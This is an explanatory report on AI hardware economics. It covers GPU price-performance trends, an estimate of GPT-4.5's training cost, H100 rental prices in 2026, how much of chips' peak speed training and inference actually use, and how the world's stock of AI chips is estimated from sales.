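### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a price and as a speed. The number format alone can do it, as a list of cheap systems in AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) shows. The list puts a gigaflop/s at $0.75 in August 2012 and $0.03 in October 2017, which implies a tenfold fall in less than four years. But the specifications beside the prices reveal that the 2012 figure is for FP64 and the 2017 figure for FP16:

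| | August 2012, $3,000 system | October 2017, $2,050 system | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per gigaflop/s, as listed | $0.75 (FP64) | $0.03 (FP16) | about 27-fold |
| In FP32 | $0.19 | $0.05 | 3.5-fold |
| In FP64 | $0.75 | $0.79 | none |

The price of FP32 computation fell at a rate of tenfold every nine or ten years, close to AI Impacts' separate finding for the period, but the price of FP64 computation didn't fall. AI Impacts itself doubts the list, which also mixes peak and measured speeds.

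The kind of chip matters as much. For 2011 to 2017, AI Impacts mostly compared gaming cards. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) includes only GPUs that developers used to train major AI models. Mixing the two can hide years of progress. The GTX 580 gaming card of 2010 delivered 3.2 billion FP32 operations per second for each dollar of its $499 launch price. An H100 at $30,000 delivers 2.2 billion. Adjusting for inflation closes most of that gap, but the comparison still shows almost no gain in more than a decade. In FP16, the format its buyers pay for, the H100 delivers 33 billion per dollar, ten times the gaming card's FP32 figure.

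List prices and street prices can also differ, though they gave similar results from 2011 to 2017. AI Impacts checked its launch prices against archived web pages from Passmark, a benchmarking company, which showed what cards cost at the time, including older and discounted ones. Speed per dollar near the top of that list doubled every 3.7 years, which is a tenfold increase in 12 years. For data-center chips, the price depends on how much of the surrounding equipment it includes. One of Epoch AI's series divides the cost of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, so the price per chip includes a share of the server and the connections between chips. The series also adjusts for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry, whereas Nordhaus used consumer prices.

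Some price series follow the cheapest machine on sale, and others follow the typical purchase. The best value in Epoch AI's data is Google's TPU v6e, at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar (speed multiplied by the number of bits). An H100 at $30,000 provides about 5 × 10¹¹, a seventh as much. Most spending still goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high, so the average buyer gets less computation per dollar than the best chip offers. A record of the cheapest hardware helps in judging what was possible, but it overstates how much computation a field's spending bought.

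Comparing only two chips is even riskier. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so Epoch AI calculates that it delivers 37 times the performance per dollar. That is growth of 1.5 times a year over about nine years, noticeably faster than the 1.37 times a year for AI chips in general.

Errors in this kind of data also tend to go unnoticed when they look plausible. AI Impacts says it repeatedly got unbelievable results and searched for the mistake behind them, and it warns that the remaining errors are probably those that produced believable numbers.

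### The cost of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without saying what it had cost to train. Epoch AI had better evidence about the size of the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost from chip-hours:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per chip-hour

The number of chips came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and from an outside estimate. Training probably ran from May to September 2024. OpenAI owned little hardware of its own that year, so a rental price is the right one to use. Epoch AI gave a range for each input, with a 10% chance that the true value was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above.

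| | Low | Geometric midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.19 billion |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits inputs whose uncertainty is proportional, so that half the estimate is as likely as twice the estimate. Ordinary averages would have given a higher figure, $480 million, because the high values pull them upwards.

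The two extremes differ by a factor of nine, but they exaggerate the uncertainty. If the three inputs are independent, the chance that all of them fall below their low values is one in a thousand. Combining the uncertainty factors as independent errors (1.58 for the chips, 1.35 for the days and 1.41 for the price) gives a factor of 1.9, so the cost has an 80% chance of lying between about $205 million and $750 million. The number of chips accounts for half of this uncertainty, measured by squared logarithms. An exact count would narrow the range to about $250–620 million, so better satellite evidence would help more than a better price estimate.

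The price per chip-hour affects the estimate of the run's dollar cost but not this estimate of its operations. The midpoints imply 185 million chip-hours, which at one-third utilization is 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP whatever OpenAI paid. Someone who knew only that the run had cost $390 million would have to guess the hourly price, and a guess of $1.50 would give twice as many operations as a guess of $3.

For GPT-4o, Epoch AI worked from compute to cost, starting with an estimated 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The geometric midpoint, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, takes about 19 million chip-hours at one-third utilization and costs $40 million at $2.12 per chip-hour.

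### Rental prices in 2025 and 2026

Until late 2025, H100 rental prices fell much as the long record would suggest. The ranges below cover the middle half of the market for one-year contracts and come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which accompanies the firm's price tables.

| Period | Dollars per H100-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 |
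| April–June 2024 | 2.20–2.50 | 2.35 |
| October–December 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 |

In five months, the price rose back to its level of nearly two years earlier. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes. SemiAnalysis also points to supply. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

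A forecaster who started from October's $1.70 and assumed that computation gets 1.37 times cheaper each year would have expected a price of about $1.49 in March. The actual price was $2.35, so the forecast would have overstated by almost 60% how much computation a dollar bought on a new one-year contract. The long-run rate describes how chip performance per dollar of purchase price improves over many years, whereas rents in a single year depend on how many people want chips and how many chips are available.

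Posted prices were a poor guide to the shortage. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which gives heavy weight to the list prices of large clouds, went from $2.84 in October to $2.80 in March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by 38%. Providers seldom change their hourly prices. By February they had sold out, so a researcher with money but no contract could not have bought compute at the posted price.

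Large developers' costs rose more slowly because they mostly rent at a fixed price for four or five years. If a company renewed contracts for a quarter of its fleet at rates 38% higher, its average cost would rise by about 10%. One-year contract prices reflect what a new buyer pays, so they suit an estimate for a start-up or a newly funded laboratory better than an estimate for OpenAI.

Prices continued to swing through the autumn. On 7 September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, 정 reports, up from $2.69 a month earlier. A B200, with a speed of 2.27 H100e, cost $6.75, or $2.97 per H100e-hour, about a tenth less than an H100. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. It cost $4.56, so customers were paying for more than arithmetic speed. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October,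 according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. But EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, transactions at specialised AI cloud companies averaged $2.74 by one index, against a median advertised price of $3.53.

By the end of November, the market had loosened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in the preceding weeks. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that rents were still up over the year as a whole, while the prices customers pay for AI models' output had plunged. Phillips attributes the plunge to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Falling prices for AI services are therefore not evidence that research compute got cheaper in 2026.

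Most of these figures for chips rented on new contracts in 2026 fall between $2 and $3.50 per H100-hour, a range with a geometric midpoint of about $2.65. At that price and one-third utilization, $1 million buys 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter less than at the $2 price typical of late 2024.

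## From peak speed to work done

The budget calculations assumed that AI chips do useful work at about a third of their peak speed. The true share, called utilization, varies from more than half in the best training runs to well under 1% when a chip generates text for a single user. Annual compute is proportional to utilization, so an error in utilization affects the estimate as much as the same percentage error in the chip count.

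### Model FLOP utilization and the 6ND rule

The usual measure for training is model FLOP utilization (MFU), a term that Google researchers introduced in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM:

MFU = operations the model's arithmetic requires ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × time)

The numerator leaves out arithmetic that training doesn't strictly require. Many training programs, for example, discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. PaLM's MFU was 46%, but its chips ran at 58% of their peak if the repeated calculations are counted. Some reports give this higher figure, called hardware FLOP utilization, which overstates the useful work done.

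For a language model, a short formula gives the number of operations required:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the same factors as the count for AlexNet. Each token takes two operations per parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which calculates one set of corrections for the parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer. OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made the rule standard.

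Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in 2024, to work through the whole calculation. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens using 30.84 million H100-hours:

operations required = 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

operations possible = 3.084 × 10⁷ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶

utilization = 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 1.1 × 10²⁶ ≈ 35%

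*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives an MFU of 38–43% while training was running. The 35% figure is an average over all the hours Meta counted, so it also reflects interruptions and perhaps some fine-tuning after the main run. That makes 35% the better figure for converting chip-hours into operations.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N in the 6ND rule must be the number of active parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Setting N to 37 billion gives a utilization of 35% of the FP16 peak, while setting it to 671 billion gives more than 600%, which is impossible.

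The rule also omits attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. In Llama 3.1 405B, attention adds 4–8% to the operations for passages of 8,192 tokens and 67–134% for passages of 131,072 tokens, depending on how one counts. 6ND therefore substantially underestimates the operations needed to train on very long texts.

### Measured values

All figures below are relative to the chips' 16-bit peak. Those for Llama 4 Behemoth and DeepSeek-V3 are calculated from the speeds and times their developers published, and the Behemoth figure assumes that Meta used H100s. The figures for Gopher and GPT-3 come from Google's PaLM paper.

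| Date | Model and developer | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta | 32,000 GPUs | 39% |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s | 35% |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 8,192–16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| February 2024 | A 175-billion-parameter model, ByteDance | 12,288 GPUs | 55% |
| April 2022 (historical) | PaLM, Google | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| December 2021 (historical) | Gopher, DeepMind | 4,096 TPU v3s | 33% |
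| May 2020 (historical) | GPT-3, OpenAI | V100s | 21% |

Utilization doubled between GPT-3 and PaLM as engineers learned to run large models on thousands of chips, but it hasn't risen steadily since. Newer chips are harder to use fully. The H100's peak 16-bit speed is 3.2 times that of its predecessor, the A100 (which ByteDance's engineers used), but the H100's memory is only about 1.6 times as fast. Good software can make up some of the difference. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reports more than 50% utilization on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, and gives 35–45% as the usual range in public benchmarks.

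Meta trained Behemoth in FP8 and used only 20% of the chips' peak FP8 speed. Each chip performed 390 trillion operations per second, about the same as the 380 to 430 trillion that Meta got from each H100 when training Llama 3.1 405B in a 16-bit format. The models differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of FP8, but it shows why a peak speed and a utilization figure must refer to the same format.

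The 15–35% range that Denain and Wu assumed when they priced training runs is for pre-training on H800s. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. The range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile in their simulation, which leaves a one-in-five chance that the true value is outside it. They chose a lower range than the default in Epoch AI's model database because the H800 has the H100's peak speed but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek-V3 is at the top of the range, which fits the unusual effort DeepSeek put into working around those connections.

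### Where the rest of the time goes

Some of the loss occurs inside each chip, while its arithmetic units wait for data. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists the H100's memory speed as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. To reach its 16-bit peak, the chip has to do about 295 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two n × n tables takes 2n³ operations and moves about 6n² bytes (two tables in and one out, at two bytes per number), or n/3 operations per byte. The chip can therefore reach its peak, in principle, when the tables are more than about 900 numbers wide, and those in large language models are much wider. But between multiplications the chip does simpler steps, such as adding two tables. Addition takes only one operation for every six bytes moved, so the chip runs at less than 0.1% of its peak during that step.

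Chips also wait for one another. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers often split its layers into stages and pass the data along like cars on an assembly line. The later stages have nothing to do at the start of each training step, and the earlier ones have nothing to do at the end. If there are p stages and the data for the step comes in m pieces, then

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

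With 16 stages and 64 pieces, each chip is idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19%. Engineers reduce this idle time by giving each chip several smaller stages. Chips that work on different text must also combine their corrections at the end of every step, and the network can delay this exchange. Adding chips makes both problems worse. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 H100s without increasing the amount of text per step, each group of chips had fewer pieces to work on, and MFU fell from 43% to 41%.

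Failures stop the whole run. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one about every three hours, mostly from hardware faults. After each one, the program restarts from its last saved copy of the model, and the work done since then is lost:

share of time lost ≈ (half the time between saves + restart time) / time between failures

If Meta had saved every ten minutes and taken ten minutes to restart, it would have lost 15 minutes in every 186, or 8%. Meta says it spent more than 90% of the time on effective training, which is consistent with a loss of about this size.

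The failure rate is one interruption per 51,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of use for a single chip. At the same rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have an interruption every 15 minutes. If each interruption wasted 15 minutes, the run would barely advance, so the largest clusters need either more reliable hardware or software that keeps the run going while it replaces a failed part.

Finally, some chips have no work. Denain and Wu point out that experiments involve waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging, whereas developers organise final training runs to keep the hardware busy. A dollar spent on experiments therefore probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. MFU doesn't capture this loss, because nobody reports the MFU of a chip that isn't running anything. For a whole fleet, the losses multiply:

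overall utilization = MFU while running × share of running time that counts × share of chip-hours in use

With an MFU of 41%, 90% effective time, and 80% of chip-hours in use (an assumption), a fleet does about 30% of the work it could do at peak speed. If the fleet mostly runs small experiments, both the MFU and the share of chip-hours in use are likely to be lower. One-third is therefore a fair assumption for a final training run but probably too high for a company's research as a whole.

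Reinforcement learning has lower utilization still. In this stage, which follows pre-training, the model attempts tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to good results. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts. Denain and Wu give two ranges for utilization in this stage, 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in the appendix, which sets out the simulation. The geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so a reinforcement learning run of known size would need about three times as many chip-hours under the second range. An estimate should allow for both ranges until better measurements appear.

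### Why generating text uses so little of a chip

A language model answers a question by first reading the prompt and then writing the answer. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of eight kinds of AI hardware, calls these stages prefill and decode. Peak speed limits prefill, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. But the chip writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters from memory for each, so memory speed limits decode, as it limits the HPCG benchmark.

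A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, just fits into an H100's 80 gigabytes. Reading them all takes 21 milliseconds:

70 × 10⁹ bytes / (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.021 seconds

A single user can therefore get at most 48 tokens per second. Each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations (two per parameter), so the chip performs at most 6.7 × 10¹² operations per second, or 0.3% of its FP8 peak. Doubling the peak speed would not increase the number of tokens this user gets per second.

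Serving many users at once brings the chip closer to its peak speed, because it can read the parameters once and produce a token for each user. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take about 295 simultaneous users. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for every token of every conversation, and it has only 10 gigabytes of memory left for them. In Llama 3.1 70B, these results take 164 kilobytes per token even at 8 bits, so only seven conversations of 8,000 tokens fit. With seven users, the chip reaches about 2% of its peak speed.

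The operator also has to choose between total output and speed for each user. In results that MLCommons published on 23 November 2026, a system built from Nvidia's Rubin chips produced 48,929 tokens per second across 1,536 simultaneous requests, or 32 per user, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). With five requests, a system of the same class gave each user 161 tokens per second but produced only 804 in total. One operator's utilization for text generation can therefore be many times another's on the same hardware.

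Ranking chips by peak speed can even put them in the wrong order. The Groq chip has about a tenth of the H100's peak speed, but it keeps all its data in fast on-chip memory. Golden and colleagues found that it performed some individual operations up to 300 times as fast as an H100. But its memory is small, so a large model has to be spread over many chips. Running Llama 3.1 70B takes from 2 to 576 chips, depending on the hardware. In Golden and colleagues' calculation for that model with a very long prompt, Groq was among the best options for decode if communication between chips took no time, but not with realistic delays.

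Estimates of computation based on electricity use can be misleading. In their measurements, Nvidia's GPUs drew 45–60% of rated maximum power during decode, so a chip can use half its full power while doing a few per cent of the arithmetic it is capable of.

### The Inference Performance Index

On 9 November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate measure of chips' capacity for inference (running a trained model). This Inference Performance Index takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). It estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip could handle, modelled on AI agents that carry out long tasks in many steps. The result is expressed in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300.

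Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this measure, one GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although its 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high. The connections between chips account for some of the difference. The GB300 comes in groups of 72 linked chips and has 1.9 times the capacity of a B300, which uses the same silicon, in a group of eight. The B300 therefore still has about 13 times the capacity of an H100 (25 divided by 1.9).

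Memory size probably explains much of the rest. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total. If a model's parameters take up 600 gigabytes, only 40 are left for conversations. Eight B300s have more than two terabytes, which leaves at least 35 times as much room for conversations with the same model. Capacity can therefore grow much faster than any single number on the specification sheet.

Li combined the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* to get the growth rates mentioned earlier, 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. Each unit of 8-bit computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Anyone using H100e to estimate how many agents the world's chips can run would have missed that gain.

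The index is a model, so its results depend on the workload it assumes, but a benchmark of real systems at least points in the same direction. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that on AgentPerf, a GB300 supported 57.5 simultaneous agents and an H200 supported 1.4. The ratio was 41, or 24 per megawatt, even though the H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same peak speed.

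### Is FLOP/s still the right measure?

These results support the broader argument that software, memory and networks now matter too much to count compute only in FLOP. The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested eight B300s for eight hours on real coding sessions. Adding shared storage for earlier parts of the conversations let them get 3.7 times as many tokens from the same chips, Nexithon Technologies reports. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated calculations the system had already done, so many of the chips' operations were useless.

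New designs make the problem worse. Besides Groq's chips, these include processors the size of an entire silicon wafer and processors whose basic operation isn't ordinary matrix multiplication. A single growth trend for FLOP/s, fitted mostly to GPUs, may not describe them. One alternative is to forecast each design separately, based on what limits it, such as memory size, communication or manufacturing.

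That would probably improve forecasts of inference capacity, but it wouldn't give a figure that can be compared across decades. No single measure except FLOP/s does. The Inference Performance Index can't be extended back to 2012, because AlexNet's graphics cards, with 3 gigabytes of memory each, could not hold the models it assumes. Memory speed is on record for many older machines, but it is a poor guide to how long a training run will take once the arithmetic units are busy. At least rough FLOP/s figures exist for machines since the 1970s, and the 6ND rule gives a training run's needs in floating-point operations too.

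The error is also limited for training. Utilization in the published runs since 2020 varied by less than a factor of three, from 21% to 55%, while the peak 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose eightfold between the V100 and the H100. FLOP, corrected for utilization, is therefore a sound unit for training and for long historical comparisons. The index is better for estimating how many agents or users recent chips can serve.

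### Utilization values for estimates

The values below are multipliers for the dense peak speed in the format shown. The pre-training values allow for failures but not for chips idle between runs. The 1980s range comes from the NEC SX-2's two Linpack scores, 4% and 68% of its peak. Measurements of experiments and text generation are scarce, so the ranges for these are judgements based on the calculations above.

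| Workload | Period | Format of the peak | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical programs on vector supercomputers | 1980s | FP64 | 15% | 4–70% |
| Training on ordinary processors | About 2010–2016 | FP32 | 17% | 8–35% |
| Training on a few GPUs | 2012–2017 | FP32 | 33% | 20–50% |
| Large pre-training runs | 2018–2021 | FP16 | 27% | 20–35% |
| Large pre-training runs | 2022–2026 | FP16 | 35% | 25–55% |
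| Pre-training on H800s | 2023–2026 | FP16 | 23% | 15–35% |
| Reinforcement learning of language models | 2024–2026 | FP16 | 5% | 1–20% |
| Research experiments, including idle time | 2020–2026 | FP16 | 20% | 5–35% |
| Generating text for many users at once | 2023–2026 | FP8 | 5% | 1–20% |
| Generating text for one user | 2023–2026 | FP8 | 0.3% | 0.1–1% |

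## Counting the world's stock of AI chips

Nobody publishes the number of AI chips in the world, so analysts estimate it from chip makers' sales. The most detailed public estimate is Epoch AI's sales database, which covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from late 2022 and other large makers from 2024. The method has five steps:

1. Find a company's revenue from AI chips in each quarter.
2. Split it among the models on sale, then divide each model's part by its average price to get the number of chips.
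3. Multiply that number by the chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100's.
4. Add up the results for all models, companies and quarters.
5. Subtract the chips that owners have not yet installed or have already retired.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates their price at $33,000 to $42,000 each, with a geometric midpoint of about $37,000. It counts each chip as 2.53 H100e because most went into rack systems that run them about 10% faster than the standalone version.

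chips = 11 × 10⁹ / 37,000 ≈ 297,000

computing power = 297,000 × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e

The low price would give 840,000 H100e and the high price 660,000. If an analyst sets prices too high in every quarter, every count will be too low, and adding up more quarters won't cancel the error.

### What the chip makers disclose

| Company | Disclosed | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue from computing hardware; total Hopper and Blackwell shipments up to October 2025 | Prices; most of the split between models |
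| Google | Its supplier Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, and the rough share from custom designs | Google's part of that revenue; prices; split between models |
| Amazon | Number of Trainium2 chips by early 2026 | Timing of deliveries; number of older chips |
| AMD | Data-center revenue; a minimum for AI chip revenue in 2024 | AI chips' share of revenue in most quarters; prices; split between models |
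| Huawei | Nothing that the estimate relies on | Number of chips, from outside analysts; 8-bit speed |

For Google, the calculation starts with Broadcom, which turns Google's TPU designs into finished chips. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that 65–70% of its AI chip revenue came from custom AI processors. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. To estimate the price of each chip, Epoch AI adds up the costs of making it and divides the total by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. Plausible margins range from 50% to 65%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,000 and $2,860.

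The split between TPU models matters even more than the price. At the prices in the database, $1 billion buys about 73,000 H100e of the older v5e or 229,000 of the v6e. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about profit margins and about how quickly Google had moved to newer models. The changes raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

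Indirect estimates can be very wrong, as Amazon's case shows. Epoch AI first estimated from data centers and analysts' reports that Amazon had received 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, and noted in its table that it was relatively confident the number was above two million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that "1.4 million chips" had landed. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, which was 44% of the Trainium2 estimate but less than 4% of the world total.

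AMD combines AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts, but it disclosed that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that AI chips made up 25–40% of AMD's data-center revenue, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

Estimates for Huawei vary most. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of the company's 910C chips, and Bloomberg reported about 300,000. The US Commerce Department gave 200,000 for all Huawei AI chips, possibly counting only those made entirely in China. Epoch AI mainly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and estimates 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, since the investment firm Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C converts to about 390,000 H100e, which is below its lower bound.

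### How well the count holds up

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided the best check on Epoch AI's model when he disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its overestimate for Hopper partly offset its underestimate for Blackwell, so its total in H100 equivalents was about 7% below Huang's.

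The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI had adjusted its price assumptions in light of Huang's numbers. After it fixed a programming error that had made prices too high, its model estimated more Hopper chips than Nvidia had disclosed, so it raised the prices again. The 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy for Nvidia.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis reached a similar total by a different method. It used known AI clusters to estimate which chips customers were buying, then scaled the result up to match Nvidia's revenue, because those clusters covered only about a fifth of spending. It estimated that the installed stock of Nvidia chips totaled 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in FP16, or 3.9 million H100e, at the end of 2024. The sales database gives about 3.5 million for Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to September 2024, and chips from before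 2022 add roughly 0.3 million. Both methods start from Nvidia's accounts, so their agreement mainly supports the assumptions about prices and models.

Manufacturing records offer another check on sales estimates, because an estimate that requires more memory than the world produced must be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes estimates of how much of the world's advanced chip wafers, packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory the leading AI chip designers used.

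The database leaves out chips designed by Meta, Microsoft, Intel, and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. For the chips the database covers, most of the 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

### From 15 million to about 40 million

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first total, more than 15 million H100e. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates this total to 8 January 2026. Those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power, and about twice that with servers, cooling and other equipment. The count included Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025.

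As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e. The number of chips was also about 20 million because slower and faster models happened to balance. The increase since the January estimate came mostly from adding the missing months, since an upward revision for Google's chips and a downward revision for Amazon's roughly cancelled.

A reasonable estimate is that chip makers had sold about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. Two calculations give totals close to this. Epoch AI reported in November that 8-bit capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that year ended in September, the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 had grown to about 42 million. The second calculation adds later quarterly sales to the same 16 million. The May figures imply sales of about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly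 sales then grew at 2.5 times a year, or 26% a quarter, chip makers sold 5.0, 6.3 and 8.0 million in the next three quarters, which brings the total to about 39 million.

Google's TPUs probably made up about 25% of the third quarter's sales. Epoch AI found that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them, equal to 2 million H100e. The number of chips rose by 65% from the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled because the newer models were faster.

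### Chips not yet installed and chips retired

Chips count as sold before anyone can use them. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 the company had cut this to "within weeks". But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, well before the finished server reaches a data center.

To allow for the delay, Epoch AI treats the stock in operation as equal to the total sold some months earlier:

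| Delay | Sales counted up to | In operation at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | December 2025 | 20 million H100e |
| One quarter | September 2025 | 16 million H100e |
| Two quarters | June 2025 | 12 million H100e |

When the quarterly figures aren't available, a growth rate gives nearly the same result:

stock in operation = total sold / g^(delay in months / 12)

The total sold tripled in 2025, so g = 3. A three-month delay gives 15.2 million H100e in operation, and a six-month delay gives 11.5 million. For September 2026, the same correction with a three-month delay gives about 31 million.

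Retired chips make much less difference. If every chip ran for exactly five years, the retired share of all chips ever sold would be 1/g⁵, or 0.4% when the total triples every year. With a three-year life, it would still be only 4%. For this reason Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its sales totals. But if the total grew by only 1.37 times a year, a five-year life would remove 21% of the chips, so an estimate for a decade of slower growth should include retirement.

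There is little evidence on how long AI chips last. Epoch AI cites a study of the supercomputer Titan in which each GPU went 2.9 years on average between failures. During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, GPUs failed at a rate equivalent to one failure per chip every nine years. Many of those failures did not destroy the chip, so hardware could last longer than either figure. In its analysis of Nvidia chips, Epoch AI assumed an average life of five years. Its estimated growth rate was still 2.3 times a year when it assumed three or nine years instead.

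### Growth in sales and growth in the stock

Epoch AI has published three growth rates that readers could easily take for competing estimates of one quantity:

| Growth a year | Doubling time | What grew | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (90% interval 2.2–2.5) | 10 months | Installed stock, FP16 | Nvidia only | 2019–2024 |
| 3.3 (90% interval 2.7–4.1) | 7 months | Quarterly sales, 8-bit | All companies in the database | 2022–2025 |
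| 2.5 | 9 months | Quarterly sales, 8-bit | All companies in the database | Since 2024 |

The rate of 3.3 is the easiest to misread. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* describes it as growth in total capacity, but the researchers fitted the trend to the amount sold each quarter. The stock grows at a different rate:

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (sales during the year / stock at the start)

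At the start of 2025 the stock, measured as all chips sold, was about 6.7 million H100e. Sales during the year were about 13.3 million, 2.7 times those of 2024, so the stock grew by a factor of 1 + 13.3/6.7, or 3.0. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, they will add about 33 million H100e to a stock of 20 million, and the stock will grow by a factor of 2.7. Even if sales stayed the same as in 2025, the stock would grow by two-thirds. When sales grow at a constant rate for many years, the stock's growth rate approaches that rate.

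A surge in sales takes time to affect the installed stock. Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. In the older Nvidia series, the installed stock grew only 1.7-fold that year, because the largest shipments came late in the year and the series includes a three-month delay for installation.

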